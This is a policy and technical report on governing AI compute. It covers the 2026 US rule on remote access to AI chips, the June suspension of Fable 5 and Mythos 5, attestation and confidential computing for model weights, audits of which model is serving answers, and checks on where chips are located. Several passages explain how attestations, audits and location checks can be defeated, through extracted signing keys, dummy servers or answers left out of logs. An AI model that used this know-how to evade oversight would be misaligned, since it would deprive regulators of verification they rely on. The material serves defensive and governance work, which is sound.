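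A "large amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure. At 40% of top speed, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore covers much smaller customers than Heim and colleagues intended.

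An operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work across several sites, because data centres that share work over a network count as one. If chips an operator already runs start serving a Chinese company above the threshold, the bureau treats the change of use as a new transfer. The operator then needs a licence, even if another company imported the chips. Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

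The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and posts, if the exporter reports the arrangement. The exemption does not cover systems that generate new content, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also requires a separate licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use. Companies with an American parent are exempt from that requirement if their suppliers file monthly reports, but not from the rule's restrictions on remote access. Amazon could therefore import chips for a data centre in Singapore without a licence but still need one to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer.

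A data centre operator has to find out who owns each customer, directly or indirectly, and who benefits from the work. The operator could need a licence to serve an otherwise acceptable Singaporean start-up if the start-up trains models for a Chinese company. Exporters must get and keep records of these checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes that the exporter knows of a violation unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. Chip sellers therefore have a strong reason to demand customer screening from data centres that American officials could not inspect.

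As an AI safety measure, the rule has large gaps. It depends on who owns the customer rather than what the customer is doing, so an American or European company with no Chinese owner can train any model without triggering a check. The rule also applies to exports and changes of use within foreign countries, so it doesn't appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips located in the United States. Still, a data centre operator that can trace its customers' owners could later use the same staff and records for safety screening.

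### Whether the rule is lawful

The bureau concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that export rules did not cover providing computing power, and it repeated this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It reasoned that the provider ships nothing to the user. The bureau had also backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it authority over remote access. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the bureau thought it needed a new law, and questions whether the bureau has the power to impose every part of the rule.

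The bureau now calls its rule a "logical extension of existing controls". Export licences have long depended on what the buyer will do with the goods, so this is most convincing for chips that have not yet left the United States, and less so for a foreign operator that imported its chips lawfully and then accepts a new customer. WilmerHale points out that the rule requires existing operators to get a licence within 90 days but doesn't identify which prohibition the licence would lift.

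The bureau also maintains that some of this renting was already illegal. A rule from October 2023 banned exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China, and the bureau says this covers chips rented to a Chinese company that uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. It has told companies that broke the earlier rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's statements about past deployments "contestable". An operator that relied on the 2009 opinion would have a reasonable defence, but it may not want to use it against the agency that decides whether it can buy more chips.

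Congress may settle the question of authority. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 (Introl, *BIS Export Policy Shift*, 2026). The bill would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access that could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026). It had not become law by early December 2026, and it will lapse in January if this Congress does not pass it. A Reuters report in The Standard listed it among several chip bills that lawmakers wanted to act on, some through the annual defence bill.

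Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the Remote Access Security Act was not one of the three measures congressional leaders had cleared for the defence bill by 4 December. One of those three, the AI Overwatch Act, has its own provisions against Chinese AI firms using advanced chips in overseas data centres. If those provisions pass, the bureau may get a firmer legal basis without the Remote Access Security Act. Until then, a court could strike down part of the rule, so anyone who relies on the rule for customer screening should put the same checks into contracts.

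### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

In June 2026 the US government used export controls against particular AI models, which Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes as the first known case. The events of Friday 12 June, three days after the models' release, were as follows in US Eastern Time:

- **5:21 pm.** Anthropic received a letter telling it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official later confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports.
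- **9:01 pm.** Anthropic had announced that it would disable both models for everyone, but Fable 5 still worked for the programmer Simon Willison in Anthropic's own applications. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, also describes running a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute through Anthropic's programming interface.
- **9:57 pm.** The script got its last answer from Fable 5.
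- **9:59 pm.** The next attempt failed, with an error message that recommended the older Opus 4.8 model instead.

Anthropic therefore took about four hours and 38 minutes to cut off this one account, but other users may have lost access earlier or later.

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order*, Anthropic shut the models down for everyone because it could not apply a nationality rule at the time. A billing address or internet connection shows roughly where someone is, but not their citizenship. A business customer may have thousands of employees using the model through one access key, or may have built it into a product for the public. Greenberg Traurig warned that compliance could extend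 to internal tools, automated agents and any other system that sent the models requests.

The customer screening in Heim and colleagues' proposal or in the remote-access rule would not have solved this, because it identifies a company and its owners, while the June order applied to individual people. To obey the order without a shutdown, Anthropic and its cloud partners would have needed proof of citizenship for every user, or a promise from every business customer that it had checked its own staff. Collecting that much identity data would be intrusive and mostly unnecessary. A regulator that wants narrow restrictions should ask for something companies can already check, such as the customer's country of registration.

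The shutdown also worked differently across clouds, depending on who ran the service. Anthropic could switch off the services it ran itself, including the programming interface that Willison tested, but on a service run by the cloud provider, such as Bedrock, a customer's access ended only when the provider acted. Willison's log doesn't record how quickly the cloud providers acted. Greenberg Traurig told companies not to assume that access had ended, and to check whether any provider was still sending requests to the models through managed services or secondary platforms. It also advised them to search their own software for other names for the models and for settings that automatically switch to the newest version.

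On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for selected government organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards that block some cybersecurity requests and pass them to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July and to AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry soon afterwards, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Cloud customers therefore waited longer than Anthropic's direct customers.

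The withdrawal worked because Anthropic and its cloud partners held all the authorised copies of the weights. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same order would have stopped only the services that companies chose to shut down.

### Amazon's part in the suspension

Besides hosting both models, Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Amazon's researchers made the discovery that led to the order by using Fable 5 to get information about how to conduct a cyberattack. It also discloses that Andrew Ng, DeepLearning.AI's founder, sits on Amazon's board.

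Anthropic's statement of 12 June did not name Amazon, and it made the discovery sound much less serious. The government had given Anthropic only spoken evidence, and the company had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order. As Anthropic described it, the technique was to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, and the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any trick, and that if this justified recalling a model, no leading developer could release one.

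Both descriptions could be accurate, since attackers and defenders both start by finding the flaw. They differ on how much Fable 5 added to what was already available. Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 is a good argument if it holds for the whole technique and not only for the examples in the report. The government's letter contained no technical details to counter it. Anthropic later blocked some of these requests, but because its models were offline, it had reason to do so whether or not it thought the requests were dangerous. Some users then complained that Fable 5 had become worse at ordinary coding and biology questions.

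The order's critics also suspected political motives. The administration had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February over military use of its models. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on the company or extreme caution about national security (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

Amazon had conflicting interests. As an investor and a seller of Fable 5, it stood to lose money from a suspension, so its researchers were less likely to exaggerate the problem. But Amazon also develops models that compete with Claude. Hosting Fable 5 probably did little to help Amazon find the flaw, since anyone with access to the model could have tried the same kind of request. A developer can still prepare for such cases by agreeing with each host on how the host's researchers will report a flaw and how long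 the developer has to respond, while leaving the host free to warn the government immediately about an urgent danger.

### What the EU can demand from a cloud host

Under Articles 91 to 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand documents and information from companies that provide general-purpose AI models, evaluate a model through its programming interface or source code, and ask the provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

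These articles apply to the model's provider and do not mention the cloud company that hosts it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are providers of the models they develop, and a cloud company that substantially modified another company's model could become the provider of the modified version. If a cloud company only hosts Claude, the AI Office must direct its demands to Anthropic. National authorities have some powers over companies that distribute AI systems, but it is unclear whether a company that rents out chips or hosts a bare model counts as a distributor.

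This matters most for evidence of misuse. Because AWS holds the Bedrock records, the AI Office could ask Anthropic for the prompts behind an incident and learn that Anthropic doesn't have them. Other laws let criminal investigators, but not the AI Office, demand stored data from cloud companies. Anthropic would also need the cloud providers to remove a model that had to be withdrawn. Developers that sell in Europe therefore need hosting contracts that require the cloud provider to preserve records for a regulator and to take a model down within a fixed number of hours.

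## Protecting model weights and proving what ran on rented hardware

A stolen copy of Fable 5 would have kept working through the June suspension. A developer that uses rented computers therefore has to keep the weights secret from hackers and, if possible, from the people who administer the machines.

If a developer promises to serve only a model that passed a safety test, regulators and customers want evidence that this model, and no other, is answering requests. The developer mainly distrusts the machine's operator, while a regulator may distrust both the operator and the developer. Confidential computing and attestation can help both to protect model weights and to prove which model ran, but they protect secrets better against a dishonest administrator than against a dishonest data center owner.

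### How attestation works

Suppose a developer wants to run a model on a cloud company's server without letting the company's staff copy it. The developer stores the weights on the server in encrypted form and keeps the decryption key elsewhere. The server gets the key only at the end of a process in which the chip's vendor has a part at almost every step:

1. During manufacture, the vendor installs a secret signing key in the chip and issues a certificate that vouches for it.
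2. When the machine starts, the chip measures its firmware and software by computing a hash of each, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code. The vendor designed the circuits and firmware that do the measuring.
3. The developer's key server sends the machine a random number. The chip signs this number together with the measurements and a public key that the protected program has just created. Because the number is new each time, the operator can't reuse a statement from before it tampered with the machine.
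4. A verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with reference values. The vendor has to publish these values for every firmware version and keep a list of certificates it has revoked. Often it runs the verifier as well.
5. If everything matches, the developer's key server encrypts the decryption key so that only the protected program can open it. The program then decrypts the weights inside the protected area.
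6. When someone finds a flaw in the firmware, the vendor has to write and sign a patch and publish new reference values. The developer then tells its key server to reject the old version.

Nvidia uses most of this process in Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for owners and renters of its data-centre chips. A program on the server collects measurements signed by the chip. Nvidia's checking service compares them with reference values that Nvidia generates when it builds the firmware, and reports a pass or a fail. The checks run daily or on demand. Nvidia also runs separate services that publish reference values and report revoked certificates, according to *NVIDIA Attestation*. Customers can compare the measurements on their own machines with Nvidia's software, but the certificates and reference values still come from Nvidia.

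A pass from Fleet Intelligence means that the chip is genuine and its firmware is in a known state, but it doesn't identify the AI model. To identify the model, the server's main processor, usually from Intel or AMD, has to measure the software that loads it, and that software has to check the AI chips before sending them anything. On many clouds, the provider supplies the firmware that starts the customer's virtual machine, so the provider must also publish reference values for that firmware. Identifying the model on one server can therefore require cooperation from a processor maker, an AI chip designer and a cloud company.

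Any of these companies could stop the model by accident. If a checking service is down, or a firmware update arrives before its reference values, restarted machines may not get their keys. A vendor that revokes a chip's certificate also shuts down every service on that chip that requires attestation. Developers can prepare for outages by running their own verifier and saving the values they have approved.

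AI developers have much less protection against a vendor that deliberately acts against them. A chip designer could sign firmware that leaks the weights and publish matching reference values, and the machine would pass every check. A government with power over the designer might order it to do this. Outside experts could look for such changes if the designer published the firmware's source code, but they would still have to trust the chip itself.

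### What Nvidia, Intel and AMD sell

MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains that early protected areas had little memory and needed specially written programs. Intel and AMD now sell processors that can protect a whole virtual machine, so ordinary software can run inside with few changes. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and keeps out the hypervisor and the cloud company's administrators. Google, Microsoft and Tencent rent out such machines.

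AI developers have begun to build products on this hardware. The Canadian developer Cohere sells Model Vault Encrypted, a service that uses Intel's or AMD's protected virtual machines. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, the Intel Trust Authority service checks the machine before a customer sends it any data. Intel therefore supplies some of the hardware and also checks it, though it is independent of Cohere and the cloud company.

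Large models also need protection across many AI chips. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need at least 13 of them, and the weights and users' data would travel over the links between chips. Nvidia's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, encrypts these links across a rack of 72 AI chips and 36 processors. VentureBeat calls it the first platform to offer confidential computing for a whole rack, and Nvidia lists it as in full production.

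**Confidential computing hardware on sale in 2026**

| Hardware | What it protects | Who can check it | Main limit for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel processors with TDX | Memory of a whole virtual machine | Intel Trust Authority, or a customer's own verifier using Intel's certificates | AI chips need their own protection |
| AMD processors with SEV-SNP | Memory of a whole virtual machine | An outside service, or a customer's own verifier using AMD's certificates | AI chips need their own protection |
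| Nvidia Hopper, including the H100 | Model and data on the AI chip | Nvidia's checking service or a customer's own verifier | Fleet Intelligence does not offer attestation for it |
| Nvidia Blackwell | Model and data on the AI chip | The same, and Fleet Intelligence | Does not cover a whole rack as one system |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 AI chips, 36 processors and the links between them | The same, and Fleet Intelligence | Large training runs need many racks |

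A single rack can serve a very large model, but the biggest training runs use thousands of racks. A verifier of such a run has to know that every component is sound and that nobody has added an unprotected machine to the group. Nvidia presented a method for confidential computing across several machines at an industry conference in June. According to the programme of the CC Summit (2026), attesting dozens of chips, processors and switches as a single system is a challenge.

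The slowdown is small in favourable conditions. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a prototype from Stanford that encrypts a user's chat messages so that only an attested H100 can read them. With a 32-billion-parameter model and inputs of about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the protection added just under 1% to the response time. The slowdown is greater for small models and short inputs, because encrypting data on its way to the chip takes up more of the total time. The researchers built the prototype only to measure speed, and nobody had audited its security.

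For Vera Rubin, Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises "near-unencrypted performance" across the rack. This is the seller's claim, so a buyer should test it with its own model. Speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle, though. A cloud company has to turn the protection on, give customers the signed evidence and keep enough suitable machines available. Ansari blames the lack of such services on product decisions of this kind.

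### How Apple does it alone

Apple avoids most of this coordination. In 2024 it introduced Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple designs the chips in the servers, writes their operating system and makes the phones that send the requests, so it can issue the keys and publish the reference values itself.

The phone acts as the verifier, encrypting a request only for servers whose software appears in a public log. Apple publishes that software for outside researchers to examine. If Apple secretly installed a different version, phones would not send requests to the servers running it. The servers delete a user's data after answering, and Apple gives its administrators no tool for reading requests while the servers process them.

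The LessWrong post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that Google and Meta also run private clouds of this kind. It warns that users must still trust the hardware maker and the outside companies that carry the traffic, among others. With Apple, users depend on one company for nearly everything, and the public log can't reveal a flaw hidden in the chip. But the log makes it harder for Apple to change the software for one targeted user without leaving evidence.

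Most AI developers can't copy Apple's control over hardware, but they could copy its public log. Deleting every request is a harder choice for them, because losing those records matters more for a model that can find software flaws than for one that summarises a text message.

### Convincing an outsider

An attestation can show that a program with a particular hash started on a genuine chip. A regulator needs more evidence to know that a tested model gave a particular answer. Someone has to build the program from its source code and get the same hash, or the regulator won't know what the program does. The program also has to hash the weights it loads, include that hash in the attestation, and sign each answer with a key that never leaves the protected area.

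Even then, the developer could run the approved model on some servers and a different one elsewhere, and attestation can't reveal machines nobody has asked about. Customers can guard against this for their own requests by rejecting unsigned answers, but a regulator who wants to rule out secret training or secret internal use would need a reliable list of all the developer's chips. That list would have to come from sales records and inspections, or from location checks, which can use the same signing keys.

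A mathematical technique called a zero-knowledge proof could show which model produced an answer without relying on a chip vendor or revealing the weights. MIRI reports that it slows the model down by several orders of magnitude, or at least hundreds of times. That might be acceptable for checking a few answers from a small model, but not for a service with millions of users.

Attestation could still make ordinary audits more useful. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they can rule out deception that would materially change their findings. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for developers of the most capable models and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It describes the top two as not yet feasible,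 for technical and organisational reasons.

Brundage and colleagues also want an audit finding to lapse automatically when its assumptions no longer hold. A changed hash would be a convenient trigger, since it would show that the model in use is not the one the auditors examined. Developers change their models and software often, so a strict rule would cause many lapses. Auditors would have to decide in advance which changes need a new review and which, such as a fix to the billing code, do not.

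### Physical attacks and hostile data centres

In 2025, several groups of researchers with physical access to servers defeated some of the protections in Intel and AMD processors, using equipment that cost far less than the servers. At least one group obtained signing keys and could then produce valid attestations for a machine that was not protected. The attacks also undermined confidential computing on Nvidia's chips, because the software that checks those chips runs on the main processor. Intel and AMD replied that they do not promise their products will stop attackers who tamper with the hardware.

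Companies that build on these processors have the same limitation. Cohere's *Security Model* lists attacks that need deep physical access among the risks its service doesn't fully eliminate. It also lists side channels, which are clues, such as timing, that a working chip leaks. The operator can still see when requests arrive, how large they are and which model they go to.

The protections are still valuable against a hacker who breaks in over the network, or a cloud employee who has an administrator's password but can't enter the machine room. These threats are much more common than a team taking servers apart. But the data centre's owner has plenty of time alone with the machines and controls the cameras and guards. If 1,000 servers each hold a full copy of the weights, the owner needs to compromise only one to steal them, and no patch or new key can take back the stolen copy.

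A developer should therefore assume that a determined state can extract weights from a data centre it controls. If the developer wouldn't give the data centre's owner an unencrypted copy of its strongest model, it shouldn't put an encrypted copy there either, unless it never sends the key. A weaker model may be worth the risk, especially if similar weights are already public.

Confidential computing is still useful for the most sensitive models. The research organisation RAND defines five security levels for model weights, the top two of which, SL4 and SL5, are for defence against the most capable states. According to Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for models that need those levels. But it should be used inside a building with trusted guards and strict controls on staff, so that an attacker has to get past both the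 people and the chip.

Ansari proposes a more modest goal for government oversight, which is to let inspectors detect tampering even if the hardware isn't tamper-proof. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses seals and cameras similarly at nuclear sites. Detecting tampering would work reasonably well for Ansari's main purpose of checking compliance with laws and treaties, since a country that breaks a seal has to explain itself. It would work badly for keeping weights secret, because the thief would already have the model by the time inspectors found the broken seal.

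Another weakness in proofs about AI models, described in Ansari's later paper, is that the company running the model may interfere with the attestation or lie about which model it uses. This company often has physical access to the server, so the 2025 attacks are a bigger problem for a regulator checking on the company than for a developer hiding weights from a hacker. Until vendors fix the weaknesses, a regulator should treat an attestation from an untrusted site as one piece of evidence and combine it with inspections.

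### Private inference and misuse

With confidential computing, the program inside the protected area can send the developer a record of prompts that the cloud company can't read, or it can send no record at all. A developer can therefore protect its weights from a host and still monitor for misuse.

Doing this on Amazon Bedrock would, however, prevent AWS from reviewing Fable customers' traffic as it does now. Either Anthropic would have to resume reviewing it, or the monitoring software would have to run inside the protected area.

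OpenAI's Private Inference would also prevent the developer from reading customers' prompts and answers. On 25 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that a small group of business customers had begun trying it. Prompts and answers stay encrypted except inside attested hardware, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026). The company is still adding suitable computing capacity and has given no date for general release. It also hasn't disclosed the technical design, according to *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* from the Chinese technology site IT之家, so outsiders can't yet judge how well it works.

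Developers have their own reasons to want such a system. OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats in the *New York Times*'s copyright suit, according to the LessWrong post.

OpenAI plans to watch for misuse with Private Safety Processing, a system it previewed in August and began to introduce in September. According to *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the requests the system compares stay on the customer's infrastructure, and OpenAI is also developing an option to store them itself under keys the customer controls. Customers who think an alert is wrong can share the conversation when they appeal.

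US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps images that its software flags and has staff review them, even for customers with zero data retention. OpenAI has not explained how this would work with Private Inference. If flagged images can leave the protected area, the privacy guarantee depends on the rules for what may leave and on who can change them.

In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali of OpenAI argues that privacy technology can support safety and that preventing misuse does not require broad access to users' data. The argument is strongest where customers would otherwise refuse any monitoring. For example, a bank may accept a monitor that reads everything if attestation lets the bank confirm that the monitor can send out only a short alert.

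Tetali acknowledges open problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Appeals raise the same difficulty as disputed alerts under Anthropic's system, because the developer can't see the evidence. During an incident, investigators might need the full text within minutes, and the customer's security staff may be asleep.

OpenAI needs to update its monitor quickly when attackers find a new technique, and every update produces a new hash. If customers must approve each version, the monitor will fall behind the attackers, but letting OpenAI approve versions alone would allow it to approve one that copies out the prompts. One compromise would be to split the software in two. OpenAI could update the detector freely and keep it secret so that attackers couldn't practise against it, while a small, public and rarely changed program controlled what could leave the protected area.

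Anthropic has worked on the same technology with a different emphasis. Its *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents the work as a way to secure both its weights and its users' data. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, sets out design principles and security risks for running a model in protected hardware. The technology could also fix a weakness in Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, whose customers can't inspect the software that reads their logs. If that software ran in an attested area, an independent auditor could examine it once, and customers could confirm that the approved version was still running.

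Even with these measures, private inference prevents human reviewers from reading a suspicious conversation without the customer's consent, so a developer could reasonably offer it only to customers it has vetted.

### What a developer can do without a vendor

A developer has most control over where its weights go. It can keep its strongest model in a few data centres whose owners it trusts, rent machines that it shares with no other customer, and send only weaker models elsewhere. It can also encrypt the weights in storage and on the network, but must decrypt them in memory to run the model.

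Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommended two-party control, under which nobody can get into an AI developer's critical systems without a colleague's approval. This makes it harder for a bribed employee, or a hacker with one person's password, to copy the weights, but it doesn't restrain the cloud company's own administrators.

Developers can also slow down a theft by limiting how fast data can leave the servers, because weights are much larger than the text a model produces. At 10 megabits a second, a 1,000-gigabyte file takes more than nine days to copy, which gives security staff time to notice. Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing data in May 2025. These limits work against hackers and dishonest employees, but an operator who controls the network can remove them, and one who controls the building can carry a disk out.

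An auditor can also check, without special hardware, which model is answering. The developer records the model's answers, and the auditor, who has access to the approved weights, reruns a random sample on a separate machine. If a share *f* of the answers came from another model, and the auditor can recognise each one, the chance of catching at least one in a sample of *n* is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 300 samples, the auditor would have about a 95% chance of detecting a substitution that affected 1% of answers.

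The auditor has to allow for small differences, since the same model can give different results on different chips. The developer also has to record the random choices the model made in producing each answer, and must not know in advance which answers the auditor will check. The biggest weakness is that a dishonest developer could leave some answers out of the record. Customers can help by keeping their own copies and giving the auditor a few to look up in the record. This works only where customers are willing to share, and it can't uncover a model that the developer uses only internally.

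## Checking where AI chips are

A regulator that has a list of a developer's chips also needs to know whether they are in their listed locations, and officials who enforce export controls have the same problem. A licence application states which company will receive advanced chips and in which country. Once the shipment arrives, officials have no reliable way to learn where the chips are running, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A server full of AI chips fits in a van, and a buyer in Malaysia can resell it to a company in China. The November rule on remote access may make such sales more tempting, because Chinese developers now have fewer lawful ways to rent the chips abroad.

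An international agreement to limit AI training would need similar checks, since inspectors can't visit a site they don't know about. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) argues that export controls offer a chance to test the methods before such an agreement exists.

### How many chips reach China

Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites an estimate that about 140,000 advanced chips were smuggled in 2024. That would have been roughly 10% of China's capacity for training AI models and 6% of its capacity for running them. Higher estimates put the shares at 40% and 30%.

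These figures rest on scattered evidence. Epoch AI collects reports of chips leaving their declared route and, separately, reports of chips on sale inside China. The second set comes from journalists who interviewed traders, saw contracts or obtained photographs. Some chips probably appear in both sets, so adding the sets together would count them twice.

Criminal cases are more detailed but cover only the smugglers who were caught. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 US officials arrested a man accused of sending China more than $300 million worth of servers with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a larger case, in which prosecutors accused people linked to the server maker Super Micro of helping to divert about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers. C4ADS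 (2026), a nonprofit investigative group, also found purchases through universities. It examined the ownership of a company that imported $4.6 billion worth of hardware. Tom's Hardware identifies the company as Megaspeed, which is based in Singapore and under investigation there and in the United States. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Outsiders have found other traces of restricted chips without Nvidia's help. In October the security firm Lava searched the internet for monitoring software that data centres had left publicly accessible. It found 4,724 Nvidia chips at internet addresses that appeared to be in China, including 32 B300s, which need a US licence for export there, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). Lava warned that the traffic might only be passing through China from hardware elsewhere, and that the finding did not prove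 a violation. Nvidia replied that the diversion in recent court cases amounted to "less than one half of one percent" and that smuggling was a "nonfactor". But that percentage excludes smuggling that was never prosecuted, so it is at best a lower limit.

The researcher Will Depue looked in AI models for evidence of the chips used to make them. Before training starts, a computer fills a model with random numbers, and the way it arranges them depends on the type of chip. Some of this pattern can survive training. Fakti.bg's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets* reports that Depue found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell generation in six models from four Chinese companies. His method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. It identifies the type of chip that produced the starting numbers but not the country it was in. A Chinese company could have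 rented Blackwell chips in Malaysia, so Depue's result is better evidence that the companies had access to the chips than that anyone smuggled them into China.

### Four ways to check a chip's location

The cheapest check is a sworn statement from the owner. It can cover every chip, including those in a warehouse, and prosecutors can charge an owner who lies in it. But a smuggler who is already forging shipping papers will probably sign a false statement too. Statements are more useful against careless companies and those with a reputation or American assets to lose.

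Site inspections produce better evidence but need trained staff, travel and the host country's permission. They can also be fooled. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors described dummy server shells that stood in for the real machines during inspections, while the real ones went to China. An inspector who only counted boxes would miss this. Switching the machines on and having each chip sign a random number would expose the dummies, although that requires the chipmaker's keys.

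In a video check, an auditor directs someone at the site to walk around with a camera. Avellar considers this less demanding than a visit but easier to stage or fake, including with AI-generated footage. Delay-based location verification, also called ping-based verification, measures how quickly a chip responds to servers in known places. It is relatively cheap and works in near real time.

**Four checks on the location of exported chips**

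| Method | Cost | Coverage | How an owner could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sworn statement | Almost nothing | Every chip, including stored and offline ones | Lie, or forge the supporting papers |
| Site inspection | High for each visit | A few sites, on the day of the visit | Show dummy servers, or move the chips afterwards |
| Video check | Lower than a visit | More sites, but only during the call | Stage the scene or fake the footage |
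| Delay-based verification | Under $1 million to set up and run for several years, in IAPS's estimate | Chips that are online and can sign replies | Extract a chip's key, or switch the chip off and invent an excuse |

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University concluded that delay-based checks and physical inspections are the two best methods. Its cost-benefit analysis found delay-based checks more cost-effective, and it recommends combining them with a small number of inspections. Avellar similarly suggests checking replies first, then sending someone or asking for a video if a result looks wrong. This would suit the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which has a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the bureau for 2027, but Avellar doubts that even this would make up the shortfall.

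Delay-based checks are of little use before a chip is installed, because a chip in a crate can't respond to them. Fudzilla reported in 2025 that US agents had hidden tracking devices in some shipments to follow chips in transit. This may catch a particular smuggling ring, but it would be impractical for every server.

GPS is accurate to between 3 and 100 metres in most cases, but IAPS points out that someone can fake its signal with about $200 of equipment, and that it may not work inside a data centre. Phone masts and wifi routers can locate a device to within 50 to 500 metres in most cities, but they depend on insecure networks and the chip would need an antenna. Delay-based checks are accurate only to between 10 and 1,000 km, depending on the method and conditions. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the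 best case at about 20 miles (32 km). That accuracy is usually enough for export controls, since the main concern is which country the chip is in.

### How a reply time limits distance

A landmark, which is a server in a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply must have come from nearby.

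Let *T* be the round-trip time, *p* the time the chip is known to need for signing, and *v* the speed of the signal. The signal covers the distance twice, so the distance *d* between the chip and the landmark has an upper limit:

*d* ≤ *v* × (*T* − *p*) / 2

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 km between the chip and the landmark. Radio signals through the air travel faster, at about 300 km a millisecond, so the chip could be farther away than the fibre limit if its owner used a chain of radio links. A strict verifier should therefore allow 150 km for each millisecond of round-trip time.

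Suppose a data centre operator says its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, and a chip answers a landmark there in 8 milliseconds. If the verifier doesn't subtract any time for signing, the chip is at most 800 km away by fibre, or 1,200 km at the speed of light in a vacuum. The chip can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur. The result also rules out the rest of mainland China, because Hainan, the nearest province, is more than 1,800 km away. It doesn't prove that the chip is in Malaysia, since Singapore and parts of Indonesia and Thailand are within range.

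Subtracting the signing time makes the limit tighter, but subtracting too much makes it too short. If the verifier subtracts 3 milliseconds and the owner has found a way to sign in 1 millisecond, the limit calculated for fibre will be 200 km too short. The verifier should subtract only the shortest time in which the chip could possibly sign, or nothing if the limit is already good enough.

A slow reply doesn't show that a chip is far away. If the chip takes 60 milliseconds to answer, it could be anywhere within 9,000 km, a range that includes both Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen. It may be in China, or it may be in the next building on a congested network. The owner can also delay a reply on purpose, but that only makes the chip look farther away than it is. An owner can't make a distant chip answer faster than physics allows. A rule should therefore require owners to produce fast replies and treat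 slow ones as a reason to investigate, not as evidence of smuggling.

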